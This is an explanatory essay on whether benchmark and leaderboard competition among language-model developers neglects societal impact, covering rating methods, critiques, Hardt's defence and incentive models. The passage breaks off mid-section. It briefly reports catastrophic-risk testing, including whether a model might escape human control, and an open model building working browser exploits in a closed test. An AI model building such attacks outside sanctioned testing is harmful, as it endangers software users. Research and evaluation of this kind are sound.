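# Does benchmark-driven scaling of language models neglect societal impact, and how could evaluation change?

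## Benchmarks, leaderboards and what is meant by societal impact

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from very large collections of text and then writes text or code in reply to requests. Its abilities come from training, and nobody can find them by reading the program, so people who build, buy or regulate models compare them using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark scores or votes. Critics say that comparing models this way rewards gains in ability and leaves the models' effects on people and society largely unexamined.

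Benchmarks shaped AI research long before today's language models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two examples. In 1987, a speech benchmark from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency showed that the best AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods. The result helped bring on a long slump in interest and funding. In 2012, an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet, a test of sorting pictures into categories, and set off the deep learning boom that led to today's models.

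### From one test item to a ranking

The simplest kind of test uses multiple-choice questions, such as this invented one: "Someone heats a sealed steel jar of air. What happens to the pressure inside? (A) It falls. (B) It stays the same. (C) It rises. (D) It drops to zero." The correct answer is C. A program sends the question to the model, finds the letter in the reply, and gives one point for C and none for any other letter, however good the model's reasoning.

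Suppose the test has 400 such items. Blind guessing would score about 25%. A model with 352 right answers scores 88%, one with 340 scores 85%, and the leaderboard ranks the first model higher. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, luck in the choice of questions would typically shift this 3-point gap by about 2.4 points, so the gap is less reliable than it looks. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, note that published results usually include very little statistical analysis of this kind.

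Many current benchmarks set tasks instead of questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, runs 657 office tasks in simulated copies of programs such as Gmail and Slack. When the model has finished, software checks the state of the simulated office. The model's score for a task is the share of objectives it completed, or zero if it broke a guardrail, a condition that held at the start and had to hold at the end. Where software cannot check the work, as with a written report, another language model usually grades it. The people who set these rules decide what counts as a good result.

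Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a well-regarded test of scientific reasoning, from its main index because the leading models had saturated it, scoring so high that the test could no longer distinguish between them.

### Votes between paired answers

A leaderboard can do without an answer key. On LMArena, the best-known site of this kind, a visitor types a request, reads replies from two models whose names the site hides, and picks the better one. The usual way to turn such votes into a ranking is a method that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every model a rating, and it chooses the ratings so that one formula matches the recorded votes as closely as possible. For model A with rating *a* and model B with rating *b*, the formula is

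$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}$$

Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one unit gives the higher-rated model a 73% chance, and a lead of two units gives it 88%. Leaderboards often convert these units to the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In November 2026, human graders compared interactive 3D scenes built by models, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports ratings of 1318 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1271 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On the Elo scale, this 47-point lead means graders would prefer Astra's scene about 57 times in 100.

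This kind of rating records only which answer voters preferred, not whether either answer was correct, safe or good for the person who asked. Developers have also found ways to game the voting.

### Composite indices

Composite indices merge many benchmarks into one number. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests in four groups that count equally: office and other knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October that 60% of the index now rests on tests whose items or answers are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with about 62, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 59.

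The weights matter a good deal when scores are this close. One coding test, FrontierCode 2.0, makes up 15% of the index, so a ten-point gain on it raises a model's overall score by 1.5 points, half the gap between first and second place. How often a model guesses at factual questions when it does not know the answer counts for only 5%. Astra ranks second with a guessing rate of 59%.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, deals with a different difficulty: most tests become too easy within months or years, so an old model and a new one may have no informative test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by estimating the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark on the same scale. Their formula for the score of a model with capability *C* on a benchmark with difficulty *D* is

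$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry curve with the benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α differs between benchmarks, and a steeper slope means that a small gain in capability raises the score more quickly. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit can place models X and Z on one scale even if they share no benchmark, as long as X and Y both took one and Y and Z both took another.

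Epoch AI scales its *Epoch Capabilities Index* so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top.

Ho and colleagues concede that no single number captures what a model can do. When Lee broke down GPT-6 Astra's results in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, the model led the index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Epoch AI holds that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but an Effective Altruism Forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, objects that the modelling assumptions determine the intervals. The objection seems right, since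 a different curve could fit the same scores and stretch the scale differently. The order of the models is more reliable than the distances between them.

A high rank also does not establish that a model is useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index, on real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

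### Where scores enter the making of a model

Developers improve models largely by scaling, which means using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Initial training on large text collections produces a base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then uses example answers, ratings of the model's replies and repeated practice on tasks with checkable results to shape how the model answers and acts. Scaling applies to both stages. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

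Benchmark scores can guide decisions all along this path. A team may train small trial models on different data mixtures and keep the mixture that scores best. It may also use scores to compare saved versions of a model during post-training, or to find weak areas to work on next. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that raising a score is expensive, but that developers have a much clearer method for doing so than for creating meaningful tests at the frontier. If that is so, developers are more likely to work on what already has a benchmark.

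Ho and colleagues compared each model's benchmark scores with those its overall capability would predict. Several of Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. They call this weak evidence that the two companies optimize for different things.

Developers usually publish a released model's benchmark scores in a system card, a document that reports its evaluations and known risks. Reuel and colleagues point out that customers and policymakers commonly rely on these figures instead of running their own tests. European Union law also uses benchmarks to help identify models that pose systemic risk.

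### Seven dimensions of social impact

The other half of the complaint is that these scores leave out societal impact. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) defines social impact as any effect a system has on people or society, whether immediate or years later, but concentrates on measurable harms. Societal impact in the ordinary sense is wider than measurable harm and includes benefits, such as a pupil learning more with a good tutor.

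Solaiman and colleagues drew on workshops with experts from industry, universities, civil society and government, and found no official standard for which impacts to evaluate or how. They propose seven dimensions of impact for a "base system", meaning a model and its components before anyone has chosen an application for it. The term is broader than "base model" because it includes models after post-training. Reuel and colleagues later used these dimensions to survey what developers and outsiders publish, and the descriptions below follow Reuel and colleagues' versions.

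| Dimension | What it covers | What an evaluator can look at |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | Skewed associations that may lead to discriminatory output | Whether a model links certain jobs or crimes with certain groups |
| Sensitive content | Hateful, violent or culturally offensive output | How often a model produces hate speech |
| Unequal performance | Worse results for some groups than for others | Accuracy by language or dialect |
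| Environmental cost | Resources that training and use consume | Electricity, carbon emissions, hardware |
| Privacy | Leaks of personal or protected information | Whether a model repeats personal details from its training data |
| Financial cost | The expense of training, running and maintaining a model | Spending on computing and infrastructure |
| Data and moderation labour | Conditions of the people who prepare data and screen content | Pay, wellbeing, exposure to disturbing material |

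Bias and unequal performance are easy to confuse, but a model can have one without the other. A model that describes nurses as women and engineers as men is biased, even if it answers everyone's questions equally well. Performance can also be unequal in a model that produces no stereotypes, for example if it answers medical questions correctly in English and wrongly in Yoruba.

An outsider can investigate bias, sensitive content, unequal performance and privacy by giving a model inputs and studying its outputs, so a benchmark for any of them is at least conceivable. Questioning a model will not reveal how much electricity its training used or what a moderator earned, so assessing environmental impact, financial cost and labour conditions requires records, which the developer usually holds.

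None of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index measures bias, privacy or environmental cost. The company publishes each model's price and cost per task alongside the index. It also tests models in 16 languages but reports those results separately. The index consists mainly of English text, so a model could get much worse in Swahili without falling in the ranking.

### Effects in society, and catastrophic risks

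Some effects appear only when people use a model, often in large numbers. Solaiman and colleagues group these under trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalization and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), a framework from researchers at Google DeepMind, treats such systemic impact as a separate target of evaluation. Its examples include changes in the labour market, political polarisation and trust in public media. To study these effects, researchers have to observe workplaces, schools or electorates, usually over months or years.

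Reuel and colleagues illustrate how the two levels are connected. An evaluator can measure biased associations in a model's output before release, but linking that bias to systemic discrimination requires a study of society. If an employer uses the model to sort job applications, for instance, the harm also depends on how recruiters use its advice and whether rejected applicants can appeal. A low bias score is therefore a reason to expect less harm, but it does not measure harm.

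Many developers also report tests for catastrophic risk, a separate body of work that examines whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, or whether it might escape human control. Bogaart and colleagues describe an example from outside the companies, in which the freely downloadable model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser in a closed test environment, for about $1,000 each. These risks are societal in the everyday sense, but Reuel and colleagues left out reports that developers had produced with the UK's AI Security Institute and with the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, because those reports cover subjects such as biosecurity. A system card may have many pages on cyberattacks and nothing about bias or energy use. Anyone who counts those pages as social impact evaluation will judge developers more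 favourably.

### Three claims inside the complaint

The charge that benchmark-driven scaling neglects societal impact combines three claims:

1. Benchmark scores attract reward and effort.
2. Developers and researchers assess societal effects less than they assess capability.
3. The reward for scores causes the neglect of societal effects.

Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. The speech and image benchmarks of 1987 and 2012 show that test results can attract money and talent, which supports the claim about reward, but they don't show whether anyone would otherwise have studied bias or energy use. Testing the claim about neglect requires counting what people actually assess. Reuel and colleagues come closest to doing this, and they found that developers report far less detail on the seven dimensions than outside evaluators do. However, their survey covers what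 developers published, and a company may run a test without publishing the result.

The claim that competition on benchmarks causes developers to neglect societal impact is the hardest to establish, because the neglect could have other causes. Some effects lack an accepted method of measurement, and a company may fear bad publicity from the findings. Both obstacles would remain without leaderboards. Good evidence would come from comparing otherwise similar developers or periods that differ in how hard developers compete on scores, or from records showing that a team moved staff and computing time from societal evaluation to raising a score.

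## The case that benchmark culture neglects society, and the case against

Critics do have an account of how competition on scores could lead developers to neglect societal effects. Its parts come from several papers, and together they make an argument with four premises:

1. Scores direct effort, because researchers and companies work on what will raise them.
2. The most prominent scores leave out societal effects.
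3. Effort is limited, so work on the omitted effects loses out.
4. Nothing else, such as law, customers or outside evaluators, makes up for the loss.

The first three claims are empirical, but the fourth is only partly so, because people who agree on what regulators and outsiders do can still disagree about whether it is enough.

### A leaderboard compared with a user

Most of the argument was already there in 2020, when Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, criticised the leaderboards of language-processing research. They borrowed the economic idea of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a good. Treating a leaderboard as a consumer is odd, as they admit, but it allowed them to compare what a leaderboard rewards with what a practitioner (someone who puts models to use) wants. In symbols, for a model *m*:

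$$U_{\text{leaderboard}}(m) = f(\text{rank of } m)$$

$$U_{\text{practitioner}}(m) = g(\text{accuracy},\ \text{efficiency},\ \text{fairness},\ \ldots)$$

The exact shapes of *f* and *g* are unknown. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky assume only that *f* never falls when the rank improves, and that *g* never falls when one property improves and the rest stay the same.

A model can become more useful to its users without becoming more valuable to the leaderboard. In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's example, three models score 92%, 81% and 78%. Raising the middle model to 91% would leave it in second place, so the leaderboard's utility would not change, although a user would get ten more right answers in every hundred. Running costs are not part of *f*, so a model too large for most people to run can still come first. Making a model work equally well for every group can improve its rank only if its overall accuracy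 also rises. They say that a ranking by accuracy neither rewards nor penalizes bias.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also supply the best counterexample to their own case, DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. It was 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and kept 97% of its language understanding. Leaderboards didn't reward its developers for this, but they still had reason to want a model that cost less to run. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reply that more people would build cheap models if rankings counted cost.

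The counterexample works better for drawbacks that affect the user than for harm to other people. A company that picks a slow model has to put up with the delays itself, but a job applicant whom a biased model screens out had no part in choosing it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky assume that practitioners value fairness, and some surely do, but practitioners' interests can differ from the applicant's. The Artificial Analysis index fits this distinction, since it is published alongside costs but includes no test of bias.

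### Scores read as general ability

A year later, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) examined what people take benchmark scores to mean. Its title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, but whose last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that presenting a benchmark as a test of "language understanding" repeats the museum's mistake, because particular people chose its finite set of items for particular purposes. They do not deny that benchmarks are useful, but they object to claims of generality. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure, and a later review of 445 language-model benchmarks found it to be common.

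This matters for the neglect argument because a buyer or minister who treats a score as a measure of general quality has little reason to ask what it leaves out. That effect is plausible, but Raji and colleagues did not test it.

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. They classed ten of the 15 most popular as tests of mathematics, at least in part, and three as tests of coding. None of the 15 fell into a category for bias, privacy or environmental cost. The closest was MMMLU, a translated test of general knowledge that can reveal worse performance in some languages. The tests presented as general were also narrow. GPQA Diamond consists entirely of chemistry, physics and biology questions, and 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of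 very hard expert questions, is mathematics.

Baack and colleagues deliberately left out system cards, where companies would be more likely to report bias tests. Their count therefore supports the premise about prominent scores but provides little evidence about everything companies assess. Fairness rankings do exist. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky mention StereoSet, which ranks language models by how unbiased they are, but it is not among the 15.

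A different reply is that capability is itself a social benefit, so ranking models by capability does not leave society out. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky partly agree, granting that a more accurate model is never worse for its user if all else is equal. A model that makes fewer mistakes about drug doses is better for patients, whatever its maker was competing for. But all else is often not equal, and the reply also assumes that test scores go with good results in people's actual work, which is an empirical question.

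### Whether scores steer research

*Evaluation for Change* (Bommasani, 2023) makes the most direct argument that evaluations steer research effort as well as measure results. On this view, an evaluation gains influence when other researchers adopt it, and it succeeds if their work then moves in the direction its creators wanted. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how strong this influence can be in machine learning, where the case for a new method largely depends on beating the best existing result on a relevant benchmark.

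Yet Bommasani also raises the strongest objection to the premise, arguing that money, computing power and engineering staff steer language-model research far more than evaluation does. Developers plan large models with scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's error falls as its size, data and computing power grow. That error usually measures how well the model predicts text, not how it scores on a public benchmark. Bommasani also cites a survey of 32 language-model projects in which only one dataset appeared in more than half of the evaluations. Some projects had no dataset in common, so developers are unlikely to be competing on a common set of benchmarks.

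The newer figures from Baack and colleagues partly support the same conclusion. They found that 63.2% of the benchmarks were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one model release. But developers did share some benchmarks. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and 74.5% of the announcements cited at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge. Developers may also compete on mathematics or coding in general without using the same test. On balance, the figures suggest that developers are pursuing similar abilities more than competing on the same tests, and they cannot show how much of the work behind a model went into its scores. Bommasani concedes that it is hard to know how research would have gone without a given benchmark. Signs that developers had tuned models to particular tests would be more direct evidence.

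### What a review of criticism can show

By 2025 criticism of benchmarks had become a literature of its own. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later. It sorted the objections into nine groups, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, narrow scope, gaming and commercial pressure. It concluded that competition often puts top scores ahead of broader societal concerns.

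Eriksson and colleagues found the publications by starting from the paper by Raji and colleagues, following its references and the later works that cited it, and repeating the process. They kept only works mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks. This is a sensible way to map objections across computer science, sociology and philosophy, but it cannot show how often benchmarks fail, because it excludes studies that found a benchmark working well. A rising number of critical publications could mean more harm, more researchers or more attention to AI.

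Following citations also turns up papers that draw on one another, and later papers can state a claim more strongly than the original did. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, in what they call an opinion paper, wrote that models with racial and gender biases can top a leaderboard and that some have. Eriksson and colleagues, summarizing that paper, wrote that deeply biased and energy-inefficient models were able to reach the top of most leaderboards. Because the second statement is a summary of the first, the two count as one piece of evidence.

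Some individual studies in the review are more informative than the total. In 2023, Blagec and colleagues compared clinical benchmarks with what medical practitioners said they needed, and found no benchmarks for the tasks practitioners requested most urgently. This weakens the reply that capability scores already track social benefit, at least in medicine. Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks helped deep learning displace other methods because scaling reliably raises its scores. If they are right, Bommasani's contrast between resources and evaluation is too sharp, because benchmarks favour whoever can afford to scale.

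Ren and colleagues found that scores on many widely used safety benchmarks rise with general capability. This correlation alone can't show whether more capable models are safer, as a defender of benchmarks could argue, or whether the benchmarks are measuring capability rather than safety. Ren and colleagues worry about the second possibility, because it would let developers present ordinary progress as progress on safety while serious biases remain.

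### Benchmarking as structural injustice

The most ambitious version of the case is also the most recent. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, apply the work of the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, for whom structural injustice can arise from ordinary, defensible actions without anyone intending harm. They find four of Young's five "faces of oppression" in benchmarking:

- **Exploitation:** many researchers work to improve scores, and large companies turn the gains into products and influence.
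- **Marginalisation:** researchers without much computing power, or who work on less widely used languages, get little recognition.
- **Powerlessness:** people take part in, or rely on, evaluations whose terms they cannot contest.
- **Cultural imperialism:** the standards of one group pass for neutral ones.

Branford and Kraft call the injustice "avoidable", the philosopher Maeve McKeown's term, because influential companies could change the system but have not.

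Much of this concerns fairness among researchers rather than harm to the public. The argument for public harm is that developers tend to neglect what benchmarks omit. Training data are expensive to collect and prepare. If a benchmark mostly tests Western facts, data about Eastern or Southern regions will not raise the score, so a developer has less reason to pay for them. The model is then less accurate about those regions but still scores well on the benchmark. As evidence, Branford and Kraft cite an analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which over-represented men and Western places.

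The analysis establishes that some tests are skewed. It does not show that any developer turned down data because it would not raise a score, and developers have other reasons to buy data. A company that wants customers in India, for example, has a motive to improve its model's Hindi regardless of what English leaderboards reward. Total effort can also grow, because high scores bring in investment, and some of that money could pay for studies of bias or energy use. Whether it does depends on what companies expect to gain. Formal models can show when competitors would neglect an unrewarded goal, but only evidence from companies can show whether they are in that position. Whether "injustice" is the right word for the result is a moral question that such evidence cannot settle.

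### Whether law and outsiders fill the gap

Regulators and auditors might cover whatever leaderboards omit, but Bommasani wrote in 2023 that regulation had had little or no visible effect on the use of most language technology, and that audits had done little to change research on it. Bommasani also gave reasons to expect change: privacy law had shaped research on privacy, and audits of face recognition had influenced research on computer vision.

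The European Union has since adopted its AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems. Branford and Kraft point out that the law itself relies on benchmarks to judge the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of these systems. A flawed benchmark could mislead regulators as well as buyers. This weakens the reply that appeals to law but does not defeat it, because a legislature can also require things that no leaderboard measures, such as records of energy use.

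Outside evaluators cover societal impact unevenly. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) names Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and METR as independent checks on developers' claims, but all three mainly test capability. The survey by Reuel and colleagues found that academic and other third-party evaluators do more to assess societal effects, but they usually lack the developers' records on energy use and labour.

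Defenders can also argue that capability tests protect the public by informing risk policy. Developers do use tests on chemical and biological weapons to judge how dangerous a model is. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared published accounts of these tests with the STREAM reporting standard and found that practice varied considerably between developers. It recommends that developers publish in advance which results would make them raise their estimate of the risk. The defence therefore holds for a few catastrophic risks, though outsiders cannot always see how a score affects a developer's judgement of the risk, and it does not extend to bias, privacy or labour conditions.

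### Hardt's defence

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, the best-known defender of benchmarks, accepts nearly everything their critics say. He sets out his position in a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), and in an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He agrees that benchmarks invite gaming, perpetuate biases, rely on poorly rewarded labour and give large companies an advantage, and he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". But he argues that they still drove progress, and that researchers should find out why before giving them up.

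Part of his answer is that model rankings hold up much better than scores. An image classifier's accuracy can change a lot from one dataset to another, but the models' ranking tends to stay the same. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

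The early history of the field also supports him. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, describe how two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, collected 1,800 handwritten characters from 50 people around 1960 so that laboratories could compare their reading machines. One method with a reported accuracy of 78.4% scored 19.6% on the shared data. Without a common test, the first figure might have gone unchallenged. Highleyman warned that the dataset was a temporary and incomplete standard, but other laboratories adopted it anyway.

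Hardt does not think the stability of the ImageNet years will carry over to language models. Developers train their models on different and often undisclosed data, so a weaker model may score higher because it was better trained for the test. He proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. In benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding a poor model to the comparison can also change the order of the best ones. As models become more capable than the people who grade them, developers turn to other models as judges, which tend to favour their own answers. Quanta Magazine sums up his view as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

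This is a good defence of benchmarks as a way to compare models and advance the technology, but it does little to answer the charge of neglect. A stable ranking can still leave out who is harmed, and AI's progress under benchmarks does not rule out that it could have progressed with more attention to its effects. Hardt's history also supports one of the critics' premises. If competition on scores drove the field for decades, then scores do direct effort.

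That also makes benchmarks a possible remedy. Bommasani wants researchers to use evaluation deliberately, to push the field towards fairness and efficiency as well as accuracy. *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of cultural sensitivity in image generators, criticises rankings for hiding the perspectives built into them but accepts that they can expose a technology's limitations and encourage developers to fix them. A societal score would have this effect only if developers had enough to gain by competing on it.

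## What game theory predicts when developers compete on scores

Paying teachers according to their pupils' test results gives them a reason to spend less time on whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed such cases with a model in which an employer rewards a worker for several tasks at once. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to benchmarks. It helps to show when a score that omits societal effects would lead a developer to neglect them, and when a designer acting in society's interest might still leave them out of the score.

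### One score for several goals

In this game, a benchmark designer first publishes a score, which is a weighted sum of results on several items. A developer then decides how much to invest in each way of improving its language model, such as a longer initial training run or more example answers in post-training.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a* | The developer's effort on each activity |
| *A* | How much a unit of each activity raises each item |
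| *C* | How quickly effort becomes more expensive, and whether work on one activity makes another dearer |
| *y* | The measured result on each item |
| Σ | The noise in the results: how much luck moves each item, and whether luck moves items together |
| *v* | The weight of each item in the published score |
| *w* | The value to society of a one-unit improvement in each item |
| *r* | How strongly the developer dislikes risk |

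Effort produces results, plus a random error ε that follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution:

$$y = Aa + \varepsilon$$

The error covers luck in the choice of test prompts and luck in training, since two runs of the same recipe can turn out differently. A developer who dislikes risk values an uncertain score at less than its average, and under these assumptions the discount is half of *r* times the score's variance. The developer therefore chooses the effort that maximizes the expected score, minus the cost of effort, minus this discount:

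$$v^\top A a - \tfrac{1}{2}a^\top C a - \tfrac{r}{2}v^\top \Sigma v$$

The discount does not depend on effort, so it drops out of the choice. More effort pays until the last unit adds as much to its cost as to the score:

$$A^\top v = Ca \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = C^{-1}A^\top v$$

Putting this effort into the first equation gives the results that a set of weights will bring about:

$$E[y] = Mv, \qquad M = AC^{-1}A^\top$$

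Haupt and colleagues call *M* improvability. Its diagonal entries show how much each item rises per unit of weight placed on it, and its off-diagonal entries show how much one item moves when weight is placed on another.

The designer values results at *w*, and also counts the developer's effort and exposure to risk as costs to society. The total surplus is

$$W(v) = w^\top M v - \tfrac{1}{2}v^\top M v - \tfrac{r}{2}v^\top \Sigma v$$

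Setting its slope to zero gives the best weights:

$$v^* = (M + r\Sigma)^{-1}Mw$$

If a score has a single item with improvability *x* and noise *s*, the best weight is *xw*/(*x* + *rs*), where *w* is the item's value to society. Without noise, the weight equals *w*. More noise reduces the weight, especially for items that effort barely improves.

### An example with capability and a social effect

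Suppose a benchmark has two items, one for capability and one for a social effect such as fewer biased answers. Society values a unit of each at 0.5, and *r* is 1. *M* is the identity matrix, so each item responds equally well to its own weight and not at all to the other's. The items differ only in noise, which has a variance of 0.25 for capability and 4 for the social effect. These numbers are invented, but bias and privacy could well be harder to measure precisely than right answers in mathematics.

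The best weights are 0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.4 for capability and 0.5/(1 + 4) = 0.1 for the social item. At these weights capability contributes 0.1 to the surplus and the social item 0.025. Dropping the social item would reduce the surplus by a fifth, even though society cares about the two equally.

Suppose a better test then reduces the social item's noise to 0.25. The item's best weight rises to 0.4, and dropping the item now reduces the surplus by 0.1, or half. The better test gains society 0.075 without any change in how much people care about bias.

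Most benchmarks combine their items in a plain average, which does badly here. With the original noise, the best equal weights are 0.16 each and yield a surplus of 0.08, while rewarding capability alone yields 0.1. Giving a noisy social test the same weight as capability can therefore be worse than leaving it out, so a missing bias test doesn't by itself prove that the designer is careless about bias.

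This defence of omission covers only noise, not weak construct validity. A model might avoid stereotypes in every multiple-choice test but repeat them in job references. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat an imperfect measure as the true goal plus an error and ask whether, among the highest scorers, a better score still means more of the goal. If the error is normally distributed, the link weakens only very slowly. If huge errors are common enough, the link can reverse, so that pursuing the score further harms the goal. Their rough rule for such cases is that selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates by score may be counterproductive, even when measure and goal have a correlation of 0.99. Haupt and colleagues assume normal errors that do not depend on effort, which rules out such a reversal.

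### When a reward for capability changes the social effect

The zeros in *M* matter more to the neglect argument than the noise does. Using the same example, we set the off-diagonal entry to −0.2, 0 or +0.2 and compare a score that gives capability a weight of 0.4 and ignores the social item with a score that uses the best weights.

| Off-diagonal entry of *M* | Social item when only capability counts | Best weights (capability, social) | Social item under the best weights |
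|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.08 | 0.33, 0.09 | +0.03 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40, 0.10 | +0.10 |
| +0.2 | +0.08 | 0.46, 0.10 | +0.19 |

A positive entry means the same work helps both items. For example, training on more languages might raise a general-knowledge score and narrow the gap between English speakers and everyone else. In that case, a developer who cares only about rank still does some social good without intending to.

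If the value is zero, the developer does nothing for the social item, but competition on capability is not the cause. Abolishing the capability score would leave the social item unchanged, so the remedy would be to reward social effects.

To argue that the race itself does damage, critics need a negative entry. An entry can be negative because an activity helps one item and hurts the other, as when longer training improves answers but uses more electricity. It can also be negative because the same engineers do both jobs, so each hour spent on coding scores makes an hour of privacy work harder to spare. This second case restates the critics' premise that effort is limited in a form that someone could in principle measure.

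Even then, harm to the social item need not mean harm overall. In the −0.2 case, rewarding capability alone still leaves a surplus of 0.06, because society also values capability. The surplus would turn negative only if a unit of the social effect were worth more than 1.25, two and a half times a unit of capability. Anyone who sets *w* has to make a moral judgement about that relative worth. A single sum also doesn't show who gains and who loses.

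Haupt and colleagues test how much the formula depends on its simple assumptions. If effort and results are related by curves instead of straight lines, the formula keeps its shape, but *M* changes with the weights, and several sets of weights may satisfy the equation. They also model two equally able developers racing for a prize. In that case another number replaces *r*, and it is negative when the prize is so large that developers put in more effort than the results are worth. The designer should then give noisy items extra weight, because adding luck to the outcome reduces that effort. In the two-item example, with *M* the identity, the number turns negative once the winner's prize exceeds the loser's by about 1.83. The case for leaving out a noisy social item is therefore weakest where rank matters most, provided there is enough noise relative to the prize for the race to have an equilibrium.

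### Tasks that the designer has not thought of

So far the designer has known every item and only had to weigh them. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study an evaluator who does not know all the tasks that matter to society. The evaluator publishes a scoring rule and the developer picks the model that will score best, but society's benefit depends on performance across all tasks, including untested ones.

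They prove that no fixed, published set of tests can guarantee the best outcome for society. The proof adds a very important task outside the test, chosen so that a model with less than the top score performs best on it. A developer who follows the score will pass over that model. They show that such a task can always exist, not that every untested task suffers. If untested abilities rise along with tested ones, as with a positive entry in *M*, the loss may be small.

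The proposed remedy is to draw test tasks at random from a private collection. A developer that cannot predict the test does best by training for each task in proportion to how likely it thinks that task is to come up. A developer that knows more than the evaluator may then work on tasks the evaluator has never heard of. But because this depends entirely on the developer's beliefs, secrecy gives a developer no reason to reduce privacy leaks if it is confident that nobody will test for them.

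Truong and colleagues tested this in a simulation built from 48 AI systems' answers to 13,542 questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They extracted eight underlying skills from the answers and let the evaluator know about only four. A simulated developer with broad awareness and enough sample tasks came close to the social optimum under random testing but stayed well below it when the tests were published. The "socially relevant" tasks were exam questions, so the result concerns breadth of ability rather than societal harm.

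### Why the race may never settle

Competition for rank among developers creates a different kind of waste. Developers can raise a model's score even without contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's own items or answers enter the training data. They can train the model on similar questions or to match the expected answer format, which is called benchmark-specific optimization, or "benchmaxxing". *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines what happens when every developer can do this.

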